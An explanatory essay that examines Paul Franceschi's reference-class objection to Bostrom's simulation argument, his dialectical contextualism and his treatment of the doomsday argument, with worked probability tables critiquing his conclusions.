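# Paul Franceschi on the simulation argument and the reference class problem

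## What does Bostrom's simulation argument say, and where does it use a reference class?

Paul Franceschi is a philosopher at the University of Corsica who writes on paradoxes of probability. In *The Simulation Argument and the Reference Class Problem* (2016), he claims that Nick Bostrom's simulation argument leads to a worrying or a reassuring conclusion, depending on which kind of simulated human its reference class includes.

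Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, published the argument in 2003 under the title *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He holds that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level of development reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

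Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once it has developed the technologies we can already see are physically feasible, above all very powerful computers. An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of the whole mental history of humankind, detailed enough that the people in it are conscious.

### The cost of simulating everyone

Bostrom starts by assuming substrate-independence, the view that conscious experience does not require a biological brain. On this view, a computer that reproduced a brain's processes in enough detail, perhaps down to the synapses, would have experiences too. He does not argue for this assumption, since many philosophers of mind already accept it. Anyone who rejects it can reject the argument, because on their view the computers would contain no people to count.

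Bostrom next estimates how much computation it would take to simulate all of human mental history. Estimates of the human brain's processing power range from about 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. Bostrom multiplied these by 100 billion people living fifty years each and got a total of roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (The product is actually about ten times higher, but this doesn't affect what follows.) A planet-sized computer could perform about 10^42 operations a second. At Bostrom's higher figure, it could simulate all of human mental history in one second using a millionth of its capacity.

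The simulated minds also need a world to observe. Bostrom (2025) concedes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that simulating a universe atom by atom may well be impossible, but the simulators need only include enough detail to make the world appear real to the people inside. They can leave out whatever is very small or very far away and fill it in when somebody looks. If an inhabitant notices a flaw, the simulators can edit that person's memory or return to an earlier saved state.

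### The fraction of observers who live in simulations

Bostrom then asks what share of all people would be simulated ones. Take four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations with both the interest and the resources to run ancestor-simulations.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that such an interested civilisation runs.
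- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

An average civilisation contributes H unsimulated people and f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated ones. Divide the simulated people by the total and H cancels, which leaves f_sim, the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

Suppose that only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that only one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each interested civilisation runs a billion. A billion is a reasonable number, because the planet-sized computer could run that many in about thirty-two years using a millionth of its capacity. Then f_P f_I N_I is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or 100,000, and f_sim is 100,000/100,001. There are a hundred thousand simulated people for every unsimulated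 one, even though f_P and f_I are both small.

With N_I still at a billion, f_sim falls to one half only if f_P × f_I falls to one in a billion, which requires at least one of the two fractions to be about one in 32,000 or less. A larger N_I would require an even smaller product. So either hardly any civilisations become posthuman, or hardly any posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations. If neither is the case, nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

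In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out a flaw in the formula that had gone unnoticed for years. H cancels only if civilisations that run simulations have, on average, as many people in their early history as civilisations that do not. If one civilisation dies out after 99 billion people have lived in it, and another becomes posthuman after one billion and runs a hundred simulations of its past, the formula gives an f_sim of 50/51, or 98%. But there are 100 billion simulated people and 100 billion unsimulated ones, so the true fraction is one half.

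Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two ways to repair the argument. The simpler is to assume that the early populations of civilisations that run simulations and those that don't do not differ by an astronomical factor, such as a million. If the civilisations that run simulations average 100 billion people beforehand, the others would need more than 100 million billion each for the argument to fail. A civilisation with a steady population of 20 billion would have to go about 100 million years without dying out or advancing to reach that number, so the assumption seems easy to grant.

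### From most observers to oneself

So far this is a claim about how many observers of each sort there are, not about any particular observer. Bostrom (2009) separates these two kinds of claim in *The Simulation Argument*, a short reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner. The third proposition there is only that almost all people with our sorts of experiences live in simulations. It is a separate thesis, which needs its own support, that a person who accepts this proposition should be very confident of living in a simulation.

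Bostrom's argument relies on what he calls the bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing else you know bears on whether you are one of them, then your credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that you live in a simulation should be x. In symbols, Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

Bostrom's 2003 paper defends the principle with an analogy from genetics. Suppose 60% of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, the part with no known function. The sequence has no noticeable effects and is not known to be correlated with any observable trait. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. This holds even though carriers have different lives and thoughts from non-carriers, because all people differ in these ways and none of the differences indicates who has the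 sequence.

The proviso about information matters because once the laboratory sends your result, you no longer need the 60% to judge your own case. Similarly, Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of someone with a notice that they are living in a computer simulation. That person would no longer need f_sim to judge whether they are simulated.

One common objection is that we might come first, before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom replies that if simulated people will vastly outnumber unsimulated ones over all of time, and none of them can tell which generation they belong to, then nearly all who guess that they came first will be wrong. This reply works only for people who cannot tell, so it also depends on the proviso.

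### A disjunction, and a third of one's credence

Even with the principle in place, Bostrom concludes only that at least one of the three propositions is true, not that we live in a simulation. His argument does not establish which one. A reader who expects nearly every civilisation to destroy itself can accept every step and still think it very unlikely that we live in a simulation.

Dividing one's credence among the three propositions takes a further judgement. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing it roughly evenly, given how little we know. His statements about the simulation hypothesis, the proposition that we live in a simulation, have varied a little since. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 piece by Bostrom for a figure of around 20%. In his reply to Brueckner, Bostrom said he believed that we probably do not live in a simulation, which is consistent with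 a credence of one third. More recently Bostrom has spoken of a "substantial probability" and declined to give a number, adding that many people who find one of the three propositions obviously true are overconfident.

Franceschi finds the paradox in the even split. Before hearing the argument, most people would put the probability that they live in a simulation at or very near zero. Afterwards, if they follow Bostrom's suggestion, they put it at about a third. A one-in-three chance that humanity never becomes posthuman, or that posthumans don't run simulations, shocks nobody, but the same chance that we live in a simulation conflicts with nearly everything we believe. This is a fair account of why the argument disturbs people, though the one-third figure comes from Bostrom's advice about ignorance, not from the formula. Franceschi tries to resolve the paradox by examining the argument's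 reference class.

### The group one counts oneself in

A reference class is the group that people count themselves in when they infer something about themselves from the proportions in that group. For example, a 25-year-old deep-sea fisherman who wants to know his risk of dying this year can look up the death rate for men of 25, which is low, or for deep-sea fishermen, which is much higher. Both rates may be accurate, and he belongs to both groups. Until he has a reason to prefer one rate, or finds a third rate for young fishermen, he cannot tell from the statistics what risk to expect. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

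The simulation argument uses a reference class to move from the fraction of observers who are simulated, f_sim, to one's credence that one is simulated. The class is "observers with human-type experiences". It must include both simulated and unsimulated people, since f_sim would otherwise be 1 by definition. The phrase "human-type" can be read more or less narrowly. Crooked Timber's *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, a blog post critical of the argument, considers the narrowest reading, on which the class contains only beings whose experiences are indistinguishable from one's own. Experiences vary so much that there may be no other such being. The argument therefore does not rule out that the unsimulated share of that class is 1, in which case the probability of being a flesh-and-blood human is also 1.

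Bostrom needs a wider class than that, and the junk-DNA case is a reason to allow one, because the 60% figure is a good guide even for people who are far from exact duplicates of each other. It is harder to say how much wider the class can be. Bostrom explains that the 2003 paper considered only ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there. Simulators might also create people very unlike their own ancestors, and it is less clear that a principle of indifference could apply to observers who differ so much from one another.

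Bostrom and Kulczycki's second repair shows that the reference class can be narrower without weakening the conclusion. They rank everyone in a given history by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor, and suppose that a person knows their own rank is one billion. Any history that reaches such a processor and has enough births contains exactly one person of that rank, however many people it contains in total. If the reference class includes only those people, the different sizes of civilisations no longer affect the comparison. If simulated histories far outnumber unsimulated ones, most people with that rank live in simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki repeat the indifference principle's condition that the person must have no further information about themselves that would show they are outside a simulation.

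Franceschi locates the reference class slightly differently, in the word "simulation". In his reading, the class is human simulations, and Bostrom tacitly limits it to one kind, very high-quality simulated people who believe they are ordinary humans. Franceschi quotes a question William Eckhardt raised about the argument in 2013: "if simulated, are you random among human sims? hominid sims? conscious sims?" Franceschi maintains that nothing in the statement of the argument gives an objective reason to prefer Bostrom's kind to simulated people who know they are simulated.

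## What is dialectical contextualism, and how did Franceschi apply it to the doomsday argument?

Franceschi's objection to the class of simulated humans applies a general method for dealing with paradoxes. He developed the method largely by working on the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end sooner than we thought. In *Éléments d'un contextualisme dialectique*, Franceschi (2014) names the doctrine behind the method "dialectical contextualism" and sets out its rules.

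### Pairs of opposites

The doctrine starts from pairs of contrary concepts, such as internal and external, static and dynamic, or extension and restriction (taking a term widely or narrowly). Franceschi calls the members of each pair its poles. Both poles must be neutral, implying neither praise nor blame, so beautiful and ugly don't qualify. They must also be simple. Red and non-red don't qualify, because "non-red" is short for "violet or indigo or blue or green" and so on.

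People often rely on a reference class when they reason about an object, and they can define that class from either pole of a pair of opposites. Under Franceschi's principle of dialectical indifference, we should give the viewpoints of both poles equal weight, other things being equal, but we may prefer one if the context supplies a reason.

Franceschi uses the term "one-sidedness bias" for defining the class from one pole and ignoring the other. Whether this is a fault depends on the context. A defence lawyer who presents only the evidence in the client's favour is doing the job properly, as is a prosecutor who presents only the evidence against, but a judge who considered only one side's evidence would be at fault. Franceschi credits similar ideas to John Stuart Mill and to the philosophers Douglas Walton and Peter Suber. Suber noted that a one-sided argument can be valid and have true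 premises, yet be defective because it omits other relevant premises that might change the conclusion.

Franceschi illustrates the bias with an argument that he traces to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. According to the argument, a company with n employees has about n² relationships between them, so as it grows, conflicts will multiply faster than staff and eventually paralyse it. The bias lies in counting every relationship as a conflict, when many are useful collaborations. Franceschi concludes that a large workforce is neutral with respect to this pair of opposites, bad in one way and good in the other. That doesn't follow, because the good and bad effects may not be equal. If nine relationships in ten are collaborations, a large workforce may be very good, and we would have to look at the company to find out.

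To apply the doctrine to a paradox, Franceschi looks for a reference class in it, and then for a pair of opposites that either yields two different versions of the paradox or makes it disappear at one of the poles. With many pairs, the paradox stays the same whichever pole we choose.

Hempel's paradox of the ravens is a simple case. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is a non-raven". A grey umbrella is a non-black non-raven, so it seems to confirm that all ravens are black, which is absurd. Franceschi asks which things count as non-ravens. If we consider only the crow family, or only birds, the umbrella confirms nothing. It counts only if the class includes artefacts, and we have no objective criterion for how wide the class should be. *The Doomsday Argument and Hempel's Problem* (Franceschi 1999) adds that there is no paradox when the class is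 definite from the start, as with an urn that holds only balls and tetrahedrons. Even the narrow class leaves some oddity, because a blue jay belongs to the crow family and would still confirm that all ravens are black.

### From 1% to 50%

*Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 1996) credits the argument to the astrophysicist Brandon Carter. The philosopher John Leslie then developed it at length. Carter and Leslie start with an urn that holds either 10 numbered balls or 1,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. Suppose you draw ball number 5. You had one chance in ten of drawing it if the urn holds 10 balls, and one in a thousand if it holds 1,000, so you should now be 99% confident that it holds only 10. They then apply this reasoning to humanity, replacing the balls with people numbered in order of birth.

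In the 2014 essay, Franceschi starts with a 1% chance that humanity will die out before the end of the 21st century. He takes the number of people who have ever lived to be 60 billion, of whom 6 billion were alive in the 2010s. If humanity ends this century, about one in ten of all the people who ever live will have been alive in that decade. If it survives, the total might reach 6 trillion, and only one person in a thousand will have been. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of extinction for someone alive in the 2010s:

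(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.5025

So the probability of extinction this century rises from 1% to 50.25%, even though we have considered only when we live and have no new evidence of a threat such as an asteroid or a disease.

### Who would be extinct?

Franceschi accepts this calculation for a given reference class, but asks who counts as human. The word could refer to the genus *Homo*, the species *Homo sapiens* or the subspecies *Homo sapiens sapiens*. The extinction of the whole genus this century would be a catastrophe. But our subspecies might disappear because a more advanced one, which Franceschi names *Homo sapiens supersapiens*, had replaced it, and he regards this as a normal part of evolution. He also considers a much narrower class, people who have never known the computer, which will soon be extinct without any cause for alarm.

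The computer example is poor because Franceschi's readers can't reason from their own birth rank in a group they don't belong to. The example of our subspecies works better because they do belong to it.

He first published this solution in French, in *Une Solution pour l'Argument de l'Apocalypse* (1998). The paper's notes include an anonymous referee's remark that with an artificially narrow notion of human being, the doomsday argument still works but "will lose its terror". In the 1999 paper, he argued that the ravens paradox and the doomsday argument both arise from an arbitrary choice of reference class.

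Leslie had already replied to this kind of objection. In a passage that Franceschi quotes, he wrote that "one can place the boundary more or less where one pleases", provided one adjusts one's prior probability to match. A red ball is also a red-or-green ball, and Bayes' theorem applies under either description. But Leslie warned against a class so wide that it counts primitive animals as observers, and against a class like everybody born on or after your own date of birth, in which you are bound to come early. He also agreed that if people all became tremendously intelligent, or acquired robot-like bodies, this would be "hardly 'doomsday' of an interesting kind".

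So Leslie and Franceschi agree that the end of a narrow class can be harmless. They disagree about how much the choice of class matters, and a small extension of Franceschi's figures can test this. Keep the 1% chance that humanity dies out this century and leaves no successors. Add a 9% chance that a new subspecies replaces ours this century and brings the total number of people to 6 trillion. The remaining 90% is the chance that our own subspecies survives and reaches 6 trillion by itself. The prior probability that our subspecies ends this century is now 10% instead of 1%, which is the sort of adjustment that Leslie asks for. Bayes' theorem gives these results:

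| Outcome | Prior probability | If we count only our subspecies | If we count successors too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| A new subspecies replaces ours | 9% | 83% | 5% |
| Our subspecies survives | 90% | 8% | 45% |

Leslie is right that the probabilities shift whichever class we choose. Franceschi is also right that the choice matters, because the same priors give a 9% chance of extinction without successors with one class and a 50% chance with the other. But he overstates his case when he calls the argument harmless for a narrow class, since it still makes extinction without successors about nine times more likely.

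His principle doesn't determine which class to use, either. It gives equal weight to a wide class and a narrow one, but biological classification has many levels. *Homo sapiens* is wide compared with our subspecies and narrow compared with the genus.

### An urn that somebody tops up

Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, examines the comparison with the urn. William Eckhardt had objected that birth ranks are not random, because people receive them in chronological order. George Sowers and Elliott Sober later made similar objections. Franceschi answers that a rank can follow chronological order and still be random. He describes a machine that secretly picks a ball at random and then releases the balls in order, starting with number 1, until it reaches the one it picked. If it stops at number 5, you should still conclude that the urn probably holds 10 balls and not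 1,000.

This shows only that our birth ranks could be random. The machine makes a random choice because Franceschi designed it to, and nobody knows of a similar choice in human history. Franceschi (2002) made this point himself in an earlier draft of *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, where he asked whether God had gathered the souls of all future humans and drawn their birth ranks by lot, and answered that we have no evidence of any such process.

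Eckhardt also objected that we cannot draw at random from a population when many of its members are not yet born. The 2009 paper models this objection with a second urn. The urn starts with 10 balls however the coin landed, and you draw ball number 5. If the coin landed heads, somebody then adds 990 more balls. You learn nothing about the coin from your draw, because you drew from the same 10 balls either way. If humanity resembles this urn, our birth rank gives us no reason to change our estimate of the risk of extinction.

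Leslie's urn is full before the draw, so it includes future people among those we might have been, while Eckhardt's urn excludes them. Leslie admitted that the doomsday argument is much weaker if the world is indeterministic and the number of people who will ever live is still unsettled. Franceschi thinks that neither side has an objective reason for its choice of urn, so he gives each a probability of one half. At this preliminary stage, he therefore has a frightening scenario and a reassuring one that are equally probable.

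He then adds colours to deal with the reference class. Red balls stand for our subspecies and green balls for its more advanced successors, and the species *Homo sapiens* consists of all the balls, red or green. Whichever urn is right for the red balls, somebody may or may not add green ones after the draw. That makes four cases, and Franceschi gives each of them a probability of one quarter:

| Urn for the red balls | Our subspecies | Successors | Scenario | Probability |
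|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full before the draw | Dies out soon | None | Frightening | 1/4 |
| Full before the draw | Dies out soon | Appear | Reassuring | 1/4 |
| Topped up after the draw | Survives | None | Reassuring | 1/4 |
| Topped up after the draw | Survives | Appear | Reassuring | 1/4 |

The frightening scenario now has a probability of 1/4, and the reassuring ones together have 3/4. Franceschi believes this reconciles the doomsday argument with our ordinary intuitions. But a probability of 1/4 is not very reassuring for anyone who started with the 2014 essay's figure of 1%.

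### Why a quarter each?

Franceschi's probabilities of one quarter depend on how he divides up the possibilities. His preliminary division gave the frightening scenario a probability of one half, and adding the successors cut this to one quarter. The final division is no more complete than the preliminary one, even though it includes the reference class. Eckhardt, for example, once imagined a future in which human brains live on inside robots. If we also ask whether this will happen, there are eight cases, only one of them is frightening, and its probability falls to 1/8. If we instead split the frightening case by its cause, into war, disease and asteroid, three of the six cases are frightening and the probability returns to one half. This is an old difficulty with principles of indifference, and Franceschi gives no reason to treat his four cases, rather than others, as equally probable.

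A more basic flaw is that the table wrongly pairs the full urn with early extinction and the topped-up urn with survival. The full urn may hold 1,000 balls, and the coin for the topped-up urn may have landed tails, in which case no balls are added. The two urn models differ only in whether our birth rank should change our estimate of the risk.

We can keep Franceschi's even split between the urns and do the calculation without these pairings. With the 2014 essay's prior of 1%, the full urn raises the probability of early extinction to 50.25% and the topped-up urn leaves it at 1%, so the average is about 26%. If there is an even chance that successors appear, the probability of a frightening extinction is half of that, about 13%. The 2009 paper instead starts with even odds between a total of 100 billion people and a total of 100 trillion. Franceschi's result for the full urn is then 99.9%,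 and the topped-up urn leaves the probability at 50%. The average rises to about 75%, and the probability of a frightening extinction to about 37%. The answer therefore depends heavily on the prior probability of early extinction, which the table of four cases leaves out.

Even the equal split between the two urns can be challenged. Leslie's admission suggests that it matters whether the number of future people is already settled, so anyone with a view on determinism has a reason to give one urn more weight than the other. Franceschi's principle allows this, since it requires equal weight only when other things are equal.

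When Franceschi returned to the doomsday argument in the 2014 essay, he left out the quarters and said only that the paradox arises with a full urn and a wide reference class, and disappears with a topped-up urn or a narrow class. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require him to treat any set of cases as equally probable. But to get a probability of extinction from it, we would still have to decide which urn and which class fit our situation.

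## How does Franceschi get different conclusions from different kinds of simulation?

Franceschi's paper on the simulation argument has three versions. The first, a 2014 preprint, applied the argument to "aware", "rough" and "cyborg-type" simulations. The popular science site io9, in *There Is Some Hope That We Aren't Living Inside a Computer Simulation*, described the cyborg type as simulations indistinguishable from humans with neural implants. The journal *Philosophiques* then published a French version, *L'argument de la Simulation et le problème de la classe de référence* (2016), and Franceschi deposited an English text of it in 2019. By then he had renamed the rough simulations "imperfect" and replaced the cyborgs with "immersion simulations", simulated lives that real people enter for a while. A simulated cyborg is very different from a real person in virtual reality, but Franceschi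 draws the same conclusions from both.

The French text is the better guide to Franceschi's meaning, because some labels are missing from the English. He calls simulated humans quasi-humans− if they believe they are ordinary people and quasi-humans+ if they know they are simulated. At one point in the English, he denies that we can infer that we are "quasi-humans", which wrongly suggests that we could not be simulated people of either kind. The French has *quasi-humains+*, so he denies only that we can infer that we are the aware kind. The English also defines quasi-humans− as people who don't know that they are human, when he means that they don't know they are simulated.

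### Two forks and three levels

Franceschi presents Bostrom's argument as two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether humanity reaches a posthuman stage. If it does, the second is whether posthumans simulate human beings. Answering no to either question gives one of Bostrom's first two propositions. If both answers are yes, simulated people far outnumber real ones, and we infer that we are probably simulated, which is the third proposition.

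Franceschi wants to explain away the rise in the probability of this third proposition, from near zero to about 1/3 if we divide our credence evenly among the three propositions. His forks suggest another even division, in which we split our credence equally at the first fork and then split the second branch's half equally, giving 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The rise to 1/4 is a little smaller but just as hard to accept.

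Franceschi looks for the solution in what follows from the two "yes" answers, and he separates three levels of conclusion. The first, "disproportion", is that simulated people far outnumber real ones. The second, "self-applicability", is that we are probably simulated ourselves. Bostrom had already distinguished these two in his reply to Brueckner. Franceschi adds a third, "unawareness", which is that we are deceived about what we are.

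Franceschi finds the argument worrying because of this deception. But in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) thought that living in a simulation would not have very radical implications, since ordinary study of the world we see would still be our best guide to how our creators had set it up. Franceschi objects that many of our beliefs would be false, because we would be wrong about which level of reality is fundamental.

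He then asks which of the three conclusions hold for each of four kinds of simulated human:

| Kind of simulated human | Do they far outnumber real humans? | Are we probably among them? | Are we deceived about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware: they believe they are ordinary humans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aware: they know they are simulated | Yes | No | No |
| Imperfect: research could reveal the truth to them | Yes | No | No |
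| Immersion: real people enter a simulated life for a while | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers in the first column are all "yes" because Franceschi assumes that posthumans would make each kind in very large numbers. He recognizes that the answers depend heavily on this assumption. If posthumans made physical copies of people instead of digital ones, and made only as many copies as there are real humans, the probability of being a copy would be 1/2. In his view, it makes no difference whether posthumans used silicon chips, quantum computers or computers built from DNA, as long as they ran enough simulations.

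### People who know they are simulated

If the argument is only about aware simulated humans, Bostrom's first proposition stays the same, and the second becomes the claim that posthumans don't make such people. If posthumans do make them, aware simulated humans far outnumber real ones. But we can't be among them, because they know that they are simulated and we believe that we are ordinary humans. Franceschi calls this conclusion reassuring because it means we are not simulated people of this kind. io9 gave a different reason, that most of the simulated people would know their own situation.

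Franceschi gives three reasons why aware simulated humans might outnumber unaware ones, or even be the only kind that posthumans make. The first is that posthumans may think it wrong to create people who are deceived about their own nature, and may forbid it. Bostrom had considered a similar ban, based on the suffering of simulated people, and pointed out that advanced civilisations would have to enforce it as well as agree on it. In *Innocence Lost* (2002), the philosopher Barry Dainton discussed the objection from deception itself. He observed that simulators might decide that the benefit of existing outweighed the wrong of being deceived. He also doubted that a ban would last, because people would want lifelike simulations for entertainment and any later generation could lift the ban.

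Franceschi's second reason is that highly intelligent simulated people would soon collect evidence that they were simulated. Bostrom thinks that simulators could easily hide anomalies. He adds that even our brains usually keep us from realising that we are dreaming, although dreams are full of anomalies.

The third reason is that the idea of a realistic but unaware simulated human may be contradictory. Simulators would have to limit simulated people's intelligence to keep them unaware, and these people would then no longer be faithful copies of humans. Bostrom's comparison with dreams gives this some support, since people tend to reason badly in their sleep. But simulators who left no visible anomalies would not need to limit anyone's intelligence, because there would be no evidence to find. Franceschi doesn't insist on this reason, and accepts for the sake of discussion that unaware simulated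 humans are possible. He notes that any who discovered they were simulated would then count as aware.

Even if all three reasons are good, they may not be enough to reassure us. In a note, Franceschi considers the case where posthumans make both aware and unaware simulated humans. He treats this as equivalent to their making only unaware ones, since a very large number of them is enough to produce the worrying conclusion. Suppose that for every real human there are 1,000 unaware simulated humans and a million aware ones. Of every 1,001 people who believe they are ordinary humans, 1,000 are wrong, and the million aware ones don't change this fraction. To reassure us, Franceschi would have to show that unaware simulated humans are rare compared with real humans, but his three reasons are mostly about how they compare with aware ones.

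### Simulations that research would expose

Imperfect simulations are very good but not flawless. Franceschi gives the example of a simulation whose scientists could discover that they were simulated only after ten years of research. Posthumans might settle for this quality to save time and computing power, which would let them run even more simulations. He says we are not in one because "we are clearly aware that we are not such imperfect simulations".

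He doesn't explain how we could be aware of this, and it is hard to see how we could. Three years into their ten years of research, the scientists in his example have discovered nothing and believe they are ordinary humans. By his definitions, they are unaware simulated humans until they finish. Any who die before then never find out. We can't tell our position from theirs unless we have already done the research that would expose a simulation like theirs.

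Franceschi might answer that our scientists have been at work for centuries and have found nothing. This is some evidence, but its strength depends on whether they have done the right research. Bostrom discusses a test, proposed by Beane and colleagues in 2014, that looks for traces of a grid in the behaviour of very energetic cosmic rays. He sees little reason to expect advanced simulators to use a technique crude enough for the test to detect, so finding no grid would be little evidence against other kinds of simulation. The centuries of research also might not have happened, because simulators could, as Bostrom mentions, skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of those parts.

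The evidence would have to be very strong to make the odds even. Suppose that for every real human at our stage of science there are 100,000 people at the same stage in imperfect simulations, and that 99% of them have already discovered the truth. That still leaves 1,000 simulated people who haven't discovered it for every real human. The odds would be even only if 99,999 of the 100,000 had found out.

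If the flaws were obvious to everybody, Franceschi would be right that we are not in such a simulation, but then the simulation could not deceive people for ten years. He also says that imperfect simulations avoid the ethical drawbacks of undetectable ones, though their inhabitants are also deceived for as long as the research takes. The "no" answers in this row therefore hold only for people who have already found out that they are in a simulation.

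### Lives that people enter for a while

Franceschi bases his fourth kind of simulation on psychiatrists' use of virtual reality to treat phobias and post-traumatic stress, in which an avatar represents the patient in a simulated environment. He imagines that advances in simulating the brain will help future people take on the personality of somebody who lived earlier, or of their own younger selves. They might do this for therapy, research or fun, and leave out the dull parts of the life. While the simulation lasted, it would seem to them like their real life. He concludes that "humans are occasionally immersion simulations, while being aware that they use them".

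People who enter these simulations know what they are doing before they go in and after they come out, but Franceschi's description implies that they don't know it while they are inside. Dainton had already examined a similar case, in which somebody worn out by a job in the 22nd century spends a couple of days in a simulated England during the Napoleonic wars, believing throughout that they are a typical person of that period. Dainton asks whether this person is the victim of a deliberate deception and answers, "In a sense, yes". He sees no moral problem, since the person chose a short and harmless delusion, but they are still deceived. Dainton even calls people "doubly deceived" when a simulation replaces their own memories and beliefs, because they are wrong about their minds as well as their surroundings.

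Franceschi could mean a milder immersion, in which people remember entering a simulation and so are not deceived. But we don't remember entering one, so we would not be among them, and the answer in the second column would have to be "no", as it is for aware simulated humans. With full immersion, either we are in a simulation now and are deceived, or we are not in one now. Neither version makes us both simulated and undeceived, the combination shown in the table.

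Franceschi considers the objection that today's virtual reality is too crude to count. He replies that convincing immersion may be only decades away, in which case the "posthumans" who provide it would belong to a generation close to ours. This may be so, but people's use of immersion simulations in a few decades wouldn't make us simulated today.

The claim that we are simulated also means something different here. In Bostrom's argument, a computer produces the simulated person's whole mind. A person in an immersion simulation has another life to return to, and may have an ordinary brain and body. Franceschi acknowledges the difference when he says that we are simulations "in this extended sense". Chalmers (2024), a philosopher of mind, uses "biosim" for the scenario in which we are biological beings connected to a simulation. Dainton makes a similar distinction between "hard" simulations,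 which manipulate a brain, and "soft" ones, which consist entirely of software.

In Dainton's hard simulations, the brain supplies the experience, so the computer doesn't need to be conscious. Immersion simulations therefore extend the simulation argument to people who reject Bostrom's assumption that computers could be conscious.

However, these simulations don't obviously produce the disproportion that Franceschi assumes. He says there would be many more of them than inhabitants of the planet, but people might spend little time in them. Somebody who lives 30,000 days and spends 100 of them immersed is in a simulation for only one day in 300.

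Dainton gets a large disproportion by comparing only days that resemble those of a particular year. He takes the world's population in 2002 as six billion, which gives about two trillion days of human experience in that year. He then supposes that civilisation lasts another 10,000 generations, with ten billion people in each, and that everybody spends one day in a simulated 2002. This makes 100 trillion simulated days, or fifty for every original one, so somebody who seems to be living in 2002 has only about a one in fifty chance of really being there. With these numbers, immersion simulations threaten our beliefs about where and when we live much as Bostrom's simulations do. A person might still find it comforting to have chosen the experience and to have a life outside it, but Franceschi bases his reassurance on the claim that they are not deceived.

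### An arbitrary preference

Franceschi concludes that the preference for unaware simulated humans is arbitrary without an objective reason for it. He regards it as a case of one-sidedness bias, with awareness and unawareness as the two poles. He says an argument about only aware simulated humans would also be biased. He also thinks that Bostrom drew the reference class too narrowly, and that a wider class would include imperfect simulations and a still wider one would add immersion simulations.

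But widening the reference class to include all four kinds would not remove the unaware simulated humans, who may be enormously numerous. Franceschi gets a reassuring answer from the aware kind because his table treats each kind as a separate class. The same difficulty arises in his more modest proposal, where the reference class contains only the aware and unaware kinds. He says that adding the aware kind is enough for a reassuring conclusion, but his earlier note treated a world with both kinds as equivalent, for the purposes of the argument, to a world with only the unaware kind.

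An anonymous referee objected that Franceschi had changed Bostrom's scenario and was discussing a different problem. Franceschi replied that his variations preserve the argument's structure, and he quoted a 2005 remark by Bostrom that this structure doesn't depend on the nature of the beings created. Bostrom's example was a civilisation that made enormous numbers of brains in vats and connected them to a virtual reality. This supports Franceschi's claim that the method of simulation can vary, but it gives less support to his case of simulated humans who know they are simulated, because the brains in vats could be as ignorant of their situation as simulated people who don't know.

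Franceschi believes he has reconciled the simulation argument with our ordinary intuitions, because he has added several reassuring scenarios to the worrying one. But the paradox he set out to solve was a rise in probability, and he never calculates what the probability should be instead of 1/3. In 2009 he gave each of his four doomsday cases a probability of one quarter. He doesn't do the same with the four kinds of simulated human, and he is right not to, since posthumans might make several kinds at once and we can't infer how many people of each kind would exist from the number of kinds. He did give a probability of 1/2 for physical copies, but he got it by comparing the number of copies with the number of real humans.

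## Does Bostrom's argument leave the choice of reference class open?

Bostrom does not seem to have replied to Franceschi's paper on the simulation argument, and none of the nineteen answers in his FAQ, which he updated in 2025, mentions Franceschi. The two had discussed the reference class, however, and Franceschi thanked Bostrom for this in his own 2009 doomsday paper. Much of what Bostrom wrote in 2003, and later in answer to other critics, also bears on the charge that his reference class is arbitrary.

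### Who you could still be

The bland indifference principle requires, in Bostrom's words, "indifference only between hypotheses about which observer you are". If you believe that you are an ordinary human, you know that you are not a simulated human who is aware of being simulated, so you should exclude such humans before you estimate your chances of being simulated.

Suppose there are 1 million real humans, 9 million unaware simulated humans and 90 million aware ones. Simulated people make up 99% of the total, but you are not one of the 90 million aware ones. Of the 10 million people you could still be, 9 million are simulated, so your credence that you are simulated should be 90%. The table shows how this credence changes with the numbers.

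| Real | Unaware | Aware | Simulated share of everyone | Credence of someone who is not aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9 million | 90 million | 99% | 90% |
| 1 million | 9 million | 900 million | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 90 million | 98.9% | 9% |
| 1 million | None | 90 million | 98.9% | 0 |

The reference class can include the aware people or leave them out. If it includes them, you start at 99% and come down to 90% once you account for not being aware. If it contains only people who think they are ordinary humans, you start at 90%. Franceschi is right that nothing forces us to use one class rather than the other, but the choice makes no difference as long as we use everything we know.

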